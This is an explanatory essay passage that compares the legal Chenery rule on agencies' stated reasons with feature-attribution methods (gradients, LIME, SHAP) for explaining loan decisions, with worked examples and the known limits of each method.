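American courts apply a strict rule about timing to federal agencies, which comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, was considering plans to reorganise the company. The SEC approved a plan that converted other people's preferred shares into shares of the new company but required the managers to surrender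 theirs for the price they had paid plus 4% interest. The SEC found no fraud, but said it was applying principles that courts had already established for people in positions of trust.

The Court held that those principles did not forbid the purchases. The SEC then argued that its long experience of reorganisations justified a stern rule, because managers largely control the timing of the process. That might have been a good reason, but the SEC had not acted on it, so the Court sent the case back. Congress had entrusted this judgement to the SEC, and a court that upheld the order on a new ground would be making the judgement itself. Justice Frankfurter (1943), writing for the Court, said it did not require "artistic refinement", only that the agency had acted on grounds that could support its order.

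Other lawmakers and judges are held less strictly to their stated reasons. Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the Supreme Court regularly upholds laws on grounds that Congress never stated, and that an appeals court may uphold a lower court's judgment even if the lower court's opinion gave the wrong reasons.

The SEC reconsidered the case and, as Justice Murphy wrote in *SEC v. Chenery Corp* when it returned to the Court in 1947, "recast its rationale, and reached the same result". This time the Court upheld the order, which raises the question of what the reconsideration had achieved.

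The U.S. Supreme Court's *DACA Decision* (2020) ruled on whether an agency could defend a decision with reasons it gave later. The DACA programme protected from deportation some people who had come to the United States as children. In September 2017 the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security ended it on the sole ground that it was unlawful. Nine months later, after three courts had found flaws in that explanation, her successor issued a memorandum that added other reasons, including policy preferences. The government argued that requiring a new decision before courts could consider those reasons would be a useless formality.

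The Court disagreed. Requiring an agency to decide again before relying on new reasons lets the public respond to them in good time. It also gives people more confidence that the reasons are not just convenient positions for a lawsuit, and courts and opponents do not have to deal with reasons that keep changing. Justice Kavanaugh argued that the rule restrains only an agency's lawyers, and the majority replied that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker".

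Under the rule, an agency may later elaborate on the reason it originally gave, but it may not add a new one. Alternatively, it may make a new decision for new reasons if it goes through the required procedure again.

The rule does not bind a private lender, but applying it to one shows how it differs from a test of truth. Suppose the refusal letter cited only the missed payment. The lender could later add the date of that payment, but not that the applicant also had no steady income, even though this is true and version 1 used it. An agency that first gave a false reason could not escape the consequences by substituting the true one. The rule holds agencies to the reasons they gave when they acted, which helps accountability but does not establish that those reasons were faithful.

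### Is this a double standard?

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argue that people demand more of AI than of one another. Human decision-making is opaque too, and we normally accept the reasons judges and officials give in everyday terms without inspecting their brains. The experiments on stockings and faces strengthen this objection, since they suggest that even sincere people may be guessing about their own reasons.

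However, society does not simply take officials at their word. People can appeal decisions, and the *Chenery* rule was made for human officials. On one legal view, officials must give reasons because nobody can see their thoughts, and the reasons let others check whether the decision fits the rules. They were never meant to describe those thoughts. But such reasons are justifications, and even a sound one may not reveal that the decision depended on something else.

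The same standard can apply to people and machines if it requires only that an account correctly identify what the result depended on. But evidence is much easier to get for machines, so it is reasonable to ask for better evidence about them. A reviewer can copy version 1, change one fact and run it again as often as needed. Nobody can rerun the loan officer's decision with one fact changed, and Nisbett and Wilson had to compare groups of people to learn what influenced them.

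Zerilli and colleagues are right that it would be unfair to require a full account of every computation in a model when nobody expects one for a brain. If the lender no longer has the version of the model that made the decision, its position is not much better than the loan officer's.

### Useful rationalisations

The psychologist Fiery Cushman argues that rationalisation helps people think. Much of what people do comes from habit, instinct and social norms, which may contain useful information that they have never put into words. When people invent reasons for such behaviour and then adopt them, they can turn some of that information into beliefs and aims they can reason with.

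A lender could benefit in the same way. Suppose nobody remembers why version 1 checks only the last two years for missed payments. A manager might suggest that older missed payments do little to predict whether someone will repay, and an analyst might test this and find it true. The lender would then have a good reason to keep the rule, but it still would not know why the designers chose two years, and it should not tell the applicant that the new reason was theirs. The benefit Cushman describes is to later decisions, so nobody has to misdescribe an earlier one to get it.

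Sheh and Monteath go further and accept that a plausible explanation is sometimes better than a true one. They suggest that when a service robot does something surprising, its user may be better off with an explanation that is easy to accept, as long as it fits the robot's behaviour in the situations where people are likely to see it. They would not allow this for investigations or legal compliance, which require the true reason. They also warn that an explanation built from outside the system can fail in unfamiliar cases, and that only testing can show where. Someone who sees a robot act every day may discover such a failure, but the loan applicant sees only one refusal and may spend a year acting on the explanation before finding out that it was wrong.

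## How attribution scores are computed

Most technical explanation methods are post hoc, but they use the model itself, unlike the manager who guessed at a reason for the refusal. They run the model, or calculate with its formula, and give each input a number for how much it contributed to one output. Researchers call the input a feature and the number an attribution score.

The most widely used methods are gradients, LIME and SHAP. For version 1 of the loan model, the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. The applicant is in the bottom row, with no steady income (s = 0), a missed payment (m = 1) and a score of 0.

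### Gradients

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each feature. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that feature rises slightly and the others stay the same. The sign of a slope shows whether raising the feature would raise or lower the output, and its size shows how strongly. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues proposed using the gradient to explain a single result. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used gradients to highlight the areas of an image that matter for a given label.

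To calculate slopes for the loan model, we have to pretend that s and m can take values between 0 and 1. The slope in s is then 1 − m, and the slope in m is −s.

| Steady income (s) | Missed payment (m) | Slope in s | Slope in m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both slopes are 0 for our applicant, as if neither fact had affected the refusal. This is the overdetermination problem again. A slope describes only what happens close to one case, and the approved applicants are at the opposite corner of the table.

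Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a remedy called integrated gradients. One chooses a baseline input x′ for comparison, moves in a straight line from it to the actual input x, and averages the slopes along the way:

score for feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. Suppose the baseline is an approved applicant, with s = 1 and m = 0. On the line from the baseline to the input, s = 1 − α and m = α, so the slope of F in s is 1 − α, which averages 1/2. Income changes by −1, so its score is −1/2. The same calculation gives the missed payment a score of −1/2. The two scores add up to −1, which is the change in F from the approved applicant to the refused one.

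This result is more sensible, but it depends on the baseline. For pictures, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an all-black image, which shows nothing, but a loan application has no obvious equivalent.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, does not need the model's formula, only the ability to run it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a procedure with these steps:

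1. Make up inputs that resemble the case.
2. Run the model on each of them.
3. Give more weight to inputs that are closer to the case.
4. Fit a simple model to the weighted results, usually a sum in which each feature has one coefficient.
5. Report the coefficients.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, z is a made-up input, π(z) is its weight and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the case and σ determines how far the neighbourhood extends.

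The loan model has only four possible inputs, so we can use them all. If they have equal weight and there is no penalty, the best fit is

g = 0.25 + 0.5s − 0.5m

LIME would therefore report +0.5 for steady income and −0.5 for a missed payment. Both signs are right, but g gives our applicant 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, when the true score is 0 and the model never gives a negative score. The fit is off by 0.25 in every row because a sum cannot reproduce a product. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful explanation of this kind if a model is far from linear even near the case. They suggest measuring the fit on the made-up inputs and showing the user the result.

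The coefficients depend on how the inputs are weighted. If an input with one changed fact counts half as much as the applicant's own, and an input with two changed facts counts a quarter as much, the coefficients become +1/3 and −1/3. If the weights are a tenth and a hundredth instead, they become about +0.09 and −0.09. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the coefficients approach 0, which is the value of the gradient. The person who chooses σ therefore influences the explanation.

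In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) worked out mathematically what LIME's standard software computes for data in tables. If the model is a weighted sum, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's weights. A feature the model ignores gets 0, apart from sampling noise. But Garreau and von Luxburg also proved that some choices of neighbourhood can make a coefficient become 0. By default, the software also divides each numerical feature, such as income, into four ranges. Applicants in the same ranges get much the same explanation, while someone just across a boundary may get a completely different one.

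### SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses this idea as the basis for SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which treats features as the team members and the model's output as the winnings.

The calculation needs a value for every set of features S that we might know about the applicant. Call it v(S). It is the model's average output when the features in S have the applicant's values and we draw the rest at random from some background population. With n features in all, the score for feature i is

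φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in the average when we learn feature i after already knowing S. The first bracket weights these changes so that the sum is their average over all the orders in which we could learn the features.

Let the background be the four combinations, equally common:

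- If we know nothing about the applicant, the average score is 1/4.
- If we know only that s = 0, it is 0.
- If we know only that m = 1, it is 0.
- If we know both, it is 0.

We can learn about income and the missed payment in either order. Whichever we learn about first accounts for a change of −1/4, and the other adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives each feature −1/8. Together they make −1/4, which is the applicant's score of 0 minus the average score.

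Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only way to divide the gap that meets three conditions. The scores must add up to the gap, missing features must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) object that this uniqueness result is meaningless because researchers define v in several ways that give very different scores. The proof establishes how to divide the gap for a given v but provides no basis for choosing v.

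The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so software usually estimates the scores. One version, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted sum as LIME does, but with weights that reproduce Shapley's formula. Estimates can be rough, as Merrick and Taly (2019) showed in *The Explanation Game* when they explained a model's forecast of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour. With 100 background cases, the time of day scored −10, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −36 to 15, so even the sign was uncertain. With the full test set as background, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1.

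### What the numbers mean

The applicant's score is 1/4 below the average of the chosen background, and the method assigns half of that gap, −1/8, to each fact. Getting a steady income would not by itself raise the applicant's score, even though the lack of one is assigned −1/8. The attributions also do not show that missed payments cause people to default, because the calculation does not use repayment data.

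Each −1/8 is an average. Merrick and Taly prove that when we draw the unknown features in this way, the result equals the average of separate comparisons with each member of the background. Each fact gets −1/2 in the comparison with the approved applicant and 0 in each comparison with the three refused combinations. The average is −1/8, which is not the score in any of the four comparisons. Averaging can hide how much a feature matters in individual comparisons. In the bicycle example, the time of day had a mean score close to 0, yet it had the largest effect in over 60% of the individual comparisons.

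If the background contains only approved applicants, and the model and the applicant stay the same, the average score is 1 before either feature is known. Learning either feature lowers it to 0, and learning the other then changes nothing, so each feature gets (−1 + 0)/2 = −1/2. If the background contains only refused applicants, the average is already 0, so there is no gap to divide between the features.

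| Background | Average score | Steady income | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four combinations | 1/4 | −1/8 | −1/8 |
| Approved applicants only | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Refused applicants only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two features share the gap equally in every row, because either fact alone is enough for a score of 0. In other cases the background also changes the balance between features. Merrick and Taly imagine a removal firm whose model, like version 1, multiplies two yes-or-no facts, so that it recommends only men who are good at lifting. Among the firm's applicants, 90% are men and 50% are good lifters. With these applicants as the background, Kernel SHAP's method gives a recommended man 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting. If the background contains all four combinations in equal numbers, both features get 0.375. The model rejects every woman with either background, but an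 auditor who saw only the 0.05 might conclude that sex hardly mattered.

Lipton's point about contrasts implies that an explanation of why an applicant was refused rather than approved should use approved applicants as the background. Merrick and Taly tried this on a model trained on data from Lending Club, a loan company. The model predicted a 0.28 risk of default for a high-income borrower, and that risk was too high for approval. The borrower's credit score, income and debt burden each had attribution scores of 0.00 when compared with all applicants, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when compared with accepted applicants. Recently opened accounts had the highest score in both comparisons, at 0.10 and 0.11.

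The choice of background data doesn't always matter. *RelShap* (2026) argues that using the training data or the full dataset makes a negligible difference when the two have similar distributions, and that problems arise when the background is heavily skewed or someone has manipulated it. Still, *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) points out that nobody can usefully interpret the scores without access to the background. A refusal letter that listed "income: −0.125" would need to name the comparison group.

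### The model or the data

We can draw values for the unknown features either by ignoring what we already know about the applicant or by sampling only from people who share the known facts. Both methods give the same scores in the loan example because income and payment history are unrelated there. In real data, features are usually related, and the second method can then give a nonzero score to a feature the model never uses.

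*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with a model that predicted deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The model had no input for body mass index. The first method gave it no importance, but the second gave it some because it correlates with features the model does use. Renting by the week could get a score from version 1 in the same way.

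The first method has a drawback too, since it may run the model on combinations of facts that no real person has. But Chen and colleagues found it more useful for explaining a refusal. They used each method to rank the features of applicants in Lending Club's data, then replaced the features in that order, one at a time, with their average values. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the first method's ranking. The model was simple, and people can't set their features to the average at will, but the result supports the first method for questions about the lender's model.

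### What attribution is good for

Attribution scores work well as starting points for people who can investigate further. A developer who sees a suspicious score can inspect the code, remove the feature or retrain the model, and loses only some time if the score was misleading. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove severe limits on what such explanations reveal about complex models, but accept that these limits may not be a big problem for debugging or exploring data.

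Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that sorted online messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The explanations showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the "Atheism" group. On new websites about religion, the program's accuracy was only 57.3%. People without expertise in machine learning then used the explanations to choose words to delete, and versions retrained without those words did better on the websites.

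In another test, the same researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw the parts of the pictures LIME highlighted, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

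Scores can also expose faults in a model's design. Sundararajan and colleagues examined a network that predicted whether a molecule would act on a given target, such as a protein. Several atoms got identical scores even though they were bonded to different neighbours, which should have made their scores differ. This happened because the network did not fully combine its information about atoms with its information about pairs of atoms.

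Giving credit to features that the model ignores can help when exploring data. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Filling in the unknown features with values from similar patients identified more of the 40 genes than filling them in without regard to similarity, and both methods beat a random ranking. A biologist choosing genes for the next experiment cares more about the disease than about one particular model, and can test the genes in the laboratory.

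## Where attribution scores fail

Suppose the lender had used a different model, which gives a score of 0.5 to anyone with exactly one of two facts in their favour, a steady income or a record without missed payments, and 0 to everyone else. With the threshold still at 0.5, this "one-fact model" approves people who have one of the two and refuses people who have both. That would be an absurd way to lend money, but the model's SHAP values for our applicant are the same as version 1's.

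| Steady income (s) | Missed payment (m) | Version 1 | One-fact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 (approve) | 0 (refuse) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 (refuse) | 0.5 (approve) |
| 0 | 0 | 0 (refuse) | 0.5 (approve) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 (refuse) | 0 (refuse) |

The background is again the four combinations, equally common. For the one-fact model:

- If we know nothing about the applicant, the average score is (0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 1/4.
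- If we know only that s = 0, it is (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 1/4.
- If we know only that m = 1, it is (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 1/4.
- If we know both, it is 0.

The first fact we learn, whichever it is, doesn't change the average, and the second lowers it by 1/4. In version 1, the first fact lowered the average by 1/4 and the second didn't change it. SHAP averages over both orders, so each fact gets −1/8 under either model and the scores don't show this difference.

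The applicant would therefore see the same score, the same average and the same two attributions from both models, although the models disagree about every other row. The applicant has to change both facts to get a loan under version 1, whereas changing either one would be enough under the one-fact model, and changing both would lead to another refusal.

Many other models give the applicant the same SHAP values. If the two middle rows have any score t, the top row 1 − 2t and the bottom row 0, both values are still −1/8. Version 1 has t = 0 and the one-fact model has t = 1/2. With t = 1/3, the lender refuses everybody. Two attribution scores are too few to determine the other three rows, and each extra yes-or-no input makes the problem worse, because it adds one attribution score but doubles the number of rows.

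A different background would give these models different attribution scores, but it would give some other models the same ones. Suppose we compare the applicant only with someone who has a steady income and no missed payment. Version 1 then gives each fact −1/2. A lenient model that refuses only people in the bottom row, and gives everyone else a score of 1, also gives each fact −1/2. Under the lenient model, changing either fact alone would get the applicant approved.

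SHAP can also give a score of zero to the feature that determined the output. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, describe a model with two yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₂. In one version, the output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, the output is −0.5 if x₂ = 0 and 1.5 if x₂ = 1. When both features are 1, knowing x₁ is enough to know the output, but knowing x₂ is not. Yet SHAP gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1/4. Learning x₁ first raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, while learning it after x₂ lowers the average from 1.25 to 1, so the two changes cancel.

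SHAP gives x₂ credit because x₂ affects the output in other rows, but someone who concluded from the scores that x₁ contributed nothing would still be wrong about this case. Létoffé and colleagues prove that there are arbitrarily many such examples, including among models with smooth outputs.

### Ruling something out

One condition for an adequate answer was that it rule out something the bare result left open. Günther and colleagues define this condition mathematically. Someone who receives an explanation starts with background knowledge, such as "the model is a decision tree", which leaves a class of possible models. Learning the result for one case removes the models that would have given a different result, which leaves a set called F_predict. Learning the explanation then removes the models that would have had a different explanation, which leaves a smaller set, F_explain.

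Removing a few models is not enough, because the rest might still be able to do anything on other cases. The explanation is informative if, for some number of randomly drawn cases S, there is a positive probability that

F_explain restricted to S ⊊ F_predict restricted to S

An informative explanation rules out at least one previously possible pattern of outputs on those cases, because no model that fits the explanation can produce it. An uninformative explanation rules out none, however many cases one looks at.

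Whether an explanation is informative depends on how complex the model might be. The table gives the main results for tabular data. An anchor is a rule, such as "income below $20,000", together with the share of cases meeting that rule that get the same result as the applicant. A counterfactual is another input that gets a different result.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if |
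|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, or any polynomial | the slopes are limited in size and can't change too fast |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree's depth is limited, or the counterfactual is certain to be the nearest |

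The proofs change a model without changing its outputs on the cases of interest. For gradients, we can start with any model that gives the right result for the applicant and change it in a tiny region around that applicant so that it has the required slopes. Its outputs on all the other cases stay the same, so we can't infer those outputs from the slopes. If slopes can change only gradually, the change has to spread over a wider region, and the explanation then limits the model's possible outputs there.

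This result is less obvious for SHAP values than for slopes, because SHAP values depend on much more of the model. But they still depend only on the model's overall average and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can put each of the other cases in its own tiny box, containing no input that shares a value with the applicant. It can then give those cases any outputs and still have the required SHAP values. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ boxes, so a tree of a given depth can do this for only a limited number of cases.

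Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results also hold for any finite number of explained cases, even if the lender is honest and computes every score exactly.

These theorems concern what a recipient can conclude with certainty when the model might be arbitrarily complex. Every real model has a finite size, so its complexity has some limit, but the recipient seldom knows that limit, and it may be too large to be useful. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could make some models improbable without ruling them out.

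Being informative is also a low standard. If the lender's model could be any table of four scores, the applicant's two values of −1/8 are informative because they rule out some models, such as one that gives everybody 0. But the values don't determine t, so the applicant can't tell whether to change one fact or both. Günther and colleagues accordingly call their condition necessary but not sufficient.

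### Which way to move

A refused applicant often wants to know whether raising some number, such as income, would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large group of methods can do no better than guessing at this question. The group includes SHAP and integrated gradients, and two properties define it:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average over the background.
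- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution is what it would get from its own function alone.

Suppose a model scores applicants using only their income, and one applicant scores 0.6 when the average is 0.4. A complete attribution method must give income 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. It gives +0.2 whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the applicant's score, because the score and the average are the same in both cases. The positive attribution here means only that the applicant scored above average.

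The general proof extends this idea. Bilodeau and colleagues show how to build a model that combines any chosen behaviour near the applicant with any chosen attribution. They leave the neighbourhood alone and adjust the model further away until the average gives the chosen attribution. This requires that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value, that the background includes some values outside the neighbourhood, and that the model class contains functions made of straight pieces. Ordinary neural networks meet this last condition.

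There are therefore always two models with the same attribution, one rising and one falling. For any rule that classifies models as rising or falling from their attributions alone, the worst success rate on rising models plus the worst success rate on falling models is at most 1, which is what tossing a coin achieves.

A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For one simple family of curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, the attribution had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables (including one of credit applications) and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range, recorded the network's output, and compared it with what a user would have inferred from the attributions.

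In almost every test, SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing, both at finding the better direction and the features the output was sensitive to. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method performed about as well as random guessing.

Plain gradients understandably succeed on questions about small changes. In the bottom row, the one-fact model has slopes of 0.5 and −0.5, while both of version 1's slopes are zero, so gradients distinguish two models that SHAP could not.

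Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs, though this can take many runs. In one of their calculations, which assumes a limit on how fast the output can change, checking whether a model is sensitive to any of ten features takes roughly 20,000 runs to succeed more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. But the answer comes from the model's behaviour, and more runs make it more reliable.

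### Many models for the same data

Another difficulty is that the same data can usually produce many equally accurate models. These models may make different predictions for individual cases, or make the same predictions but differ in which features matter. Researchers call this model multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

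The lender could have made exactly the same decisions with a different formula. Suppose it averages the two favourable facts, so that the score is (s + (1 − m)) / 2, and raises the threshold to 0.75. Only people with a steady income and no missed payment pass, as under version 1. Now take the applicant in the second row of the table, who has a steady income and a missed payment, and compute SHAP values with all four combinations as the background:

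| Model | Steady income | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +1/8 | −3/8 |
| Averaging formula | +1/4 | −1/4 |

Version 1 counts the missed payment three times as much as the income, while the averaging formula counts them equally. The two formulas produce different scores but reach the same decisions. Both calculations are correct, but they explain only the scores.

This happens often with real data. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana B (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between models that gave the same predictions, using 24 datasets. In 35.4% of them, the two models' SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. Models of the same type mostly agreed. The disagreements were concentrated between types, especially between linear models, which add up separate contributions, and models built from decision trees, which can make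 one feature's effect depend on another. Thackshanaramana B argues that more data will not close this gap if the features interact, as income and payment history do in version 1.

Retraining a model of the same type can also change its explanation. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by their importance across a whole model, for instance by the average size of their SHAP values. They name three properties one might want from such a ranking:

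- **Faithful:** if the model gives one feature more importance than another, the ranking puts it higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training process might produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness of SHAP.)

A ranking of correlated features provably cannot be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose income and debt ratio carry much the same information, and one training run produces a model that relies more on income while another produces one that relies more on debt ratio. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it puts income first for both models, which makes it unfaithful to the model that relies more on debt ratio.

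Caraker and colleagues checked the four-line argument with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. It depends on the assumption that training can produce models with opposite feature rankings. They argue that this is unavoidable if two correlated features are equally useful and training involves chance, as it usually does. They report that in a credit model with income and debt ratio, each can rank as the main factor in about half of 20 training runs that differ only in their random starting point. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

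Their estimates of how much more one of two correlated features will count than the other are much rougher. For gradient boosting, which builds a series of trees that each correct the earlier ones, the basic formula for this ratio is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. At ρ = 0.9 it predicts a ratio of about 5.3, but in their own tests the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. The impossibility proof doesn't use this formula.

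Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. They train about 25 models, average the importance scores and report ties between features that the data can't separate. In artificial data, this reduced how often correlated features swapped places from 16–19% to 3–4%. One pair of features in a breast cancer dataset still swapped places 29.8% of the time with 25 models, and stopped only with 50.

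For a single decision, it is better to give up stability. One model refused the applicant, and an average over 24 others that the lender never used would describe what such models tend to do. A scientist may want that average, but it could credit a feature that had no effect on this refusal. The theorem therefore still allows a faithful explanation of one decision, but that explanation may depend on chance differences in training, which could matter to someone who wants to contest the decision.

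### When the methods disagree

Attribution methods can disagree about the same prediction, so an analyst who distrusts one may not be able to check it by trying others. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

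Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP, gradients and integrated gradients, on four datasets. One network used only seven features to predict whether defendants would be rated a high risk of reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of these features were negatively correlated for several defendants, meaning that features near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other. On news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. But methods sometimes agreed well. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on photographs when both worked with large patches of the image.

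In 86% of responses, people asked to choose between conflicting explanations either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do. They chose SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it.

Attribution methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Gradients, SHAP and LIME gave three different pairs of numbers for the applicant in the bottom row, and each pair was a correct answer to a different question about the same formula. The analyst has to decide which question the applicant asked, and can't do that by choosing the result that most methods give.

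Attribution scores also depend on how the data is represented. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME before and after replacing exact ages with age bands. The share of the explanation assigned to age changed 3 to 14 times as much with SHAP as with LIME. When only the random sampling changed, LIME's explanations varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. SHAP's larger response to the age bands may be partly due to its definition, because its values must add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output. LIME's simplified model can absorb a shift in its constant term.

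Disagreement also gives the provider of an explanation some freedom to choose, and Günther and colleagues note that providers can even make a model's explanations look harmless.

### Do the scores depend on the model?

Some attribution methods fail a much easier test than predicting what a model will do. For images, people usually display attribution scores as a saliency map, which highlights the important areas. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether these maps change when someone destroys what the model has learned.

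"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests of attribution maps. The first replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. Maps from plain gradients changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, stayed almost the same even after every layer had been randomised. The second test shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a network could only memorise them. If a map stays the same after this, it can't be explaining anything the network learned about how images relate to their labels.

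In the integrated gradients map, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had random weights, so a person looking at the map might well have noticed nothing wrong. But the pattern of positive and negative scores broke down almost immediately. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a model, produces pictures that look much like some of these maps.

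*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the result depends on the task. If a picture contains only one object, many different maps will highlight it. The researchers therefore made images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to recognise the shape and another to recognise the digit. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object each network was trained to recognise, so it passed. This weakens the case against that method, but the tests are still useful for rejecting an explanation that doesn't respond to the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative for the task at hand.

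Comparing trained models with models that have random weights has since revealed problems with newer methods. Some researchers split a language model's internal activity into features, ask another language model to describe each one, and score the descriptions by how well they predict which texts activate the feature. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found similar scores for trained and random models. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a description captures something the model learned.

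### Adding guarantees or narrowing the use

People who defend attribution scores can accept all these results and still argue that the scores are worth having if they come with other information. The positive results from Günther and colleagues support this. An uninformative explanation can become informative if the recipient also learns that the model is simple, or that the explanation stays much the same for similar cases. For example, a lender might state how deep its decision trees are.

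Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, offer a stability guarantee that works for any model. They treat an explanation as a list of the most important features and hide all the others from the model. They then reveal a few hidden features at random. The "stability rate" is the proportion of such additions that leave the prediction unchanged. In one of their examples, the patches of a photograph that LIME selected were enough for a classifier to label it a sea turtle, but revealing three more patches changed the label to coral reef.

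Anyone who can run the model can estimate this rate by sampling. To be within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ, one needs

N ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, that is 738 runs, however many features the model has. Earlier guarantees required replacing the model with a smoothed version, which averages its predictions over inputs with random features removed. Heavy smoothing makes a model less accurate, and the guarantee then applies to the smoothed model, which may not be the one that made the decision. Jin and colleagues found that mild smoothing can improve stability at little cost in accuracy, but their method does not need it.

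A guarantee helps only with the question it covers. The explanation "no steady income and a missed payment" has a perfect stability rate under both version 1 and the one-fact model, because it includes every feature, leaving none to reveal. But the applicant still can't learn from it what to change.

Smoothness does not guarantee reliable attribution scores either. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem still holds for models whose output can change only at a limited rate, and the misleading zeros that Létoffé and colleagues found also occur in such models. Limiting how fast the slopes can change makes gradients informative, but it does not necessarily fix SHAP. Anyone who offers a smoothness guarantee has to show that it supports the conclusion the recipient will draw from the particular method used.

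The alternative is to use the scores only where someone will check the conclusions drawn from them, as developers can when they debug a model. The lender can also check before it writes to the applicant, by running version 1 on the other three rows of the table. Those runs would show which changes lead to approval, which can't be determined from the two values of −1/8.

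## Counterfactual explanations and contesting a decision

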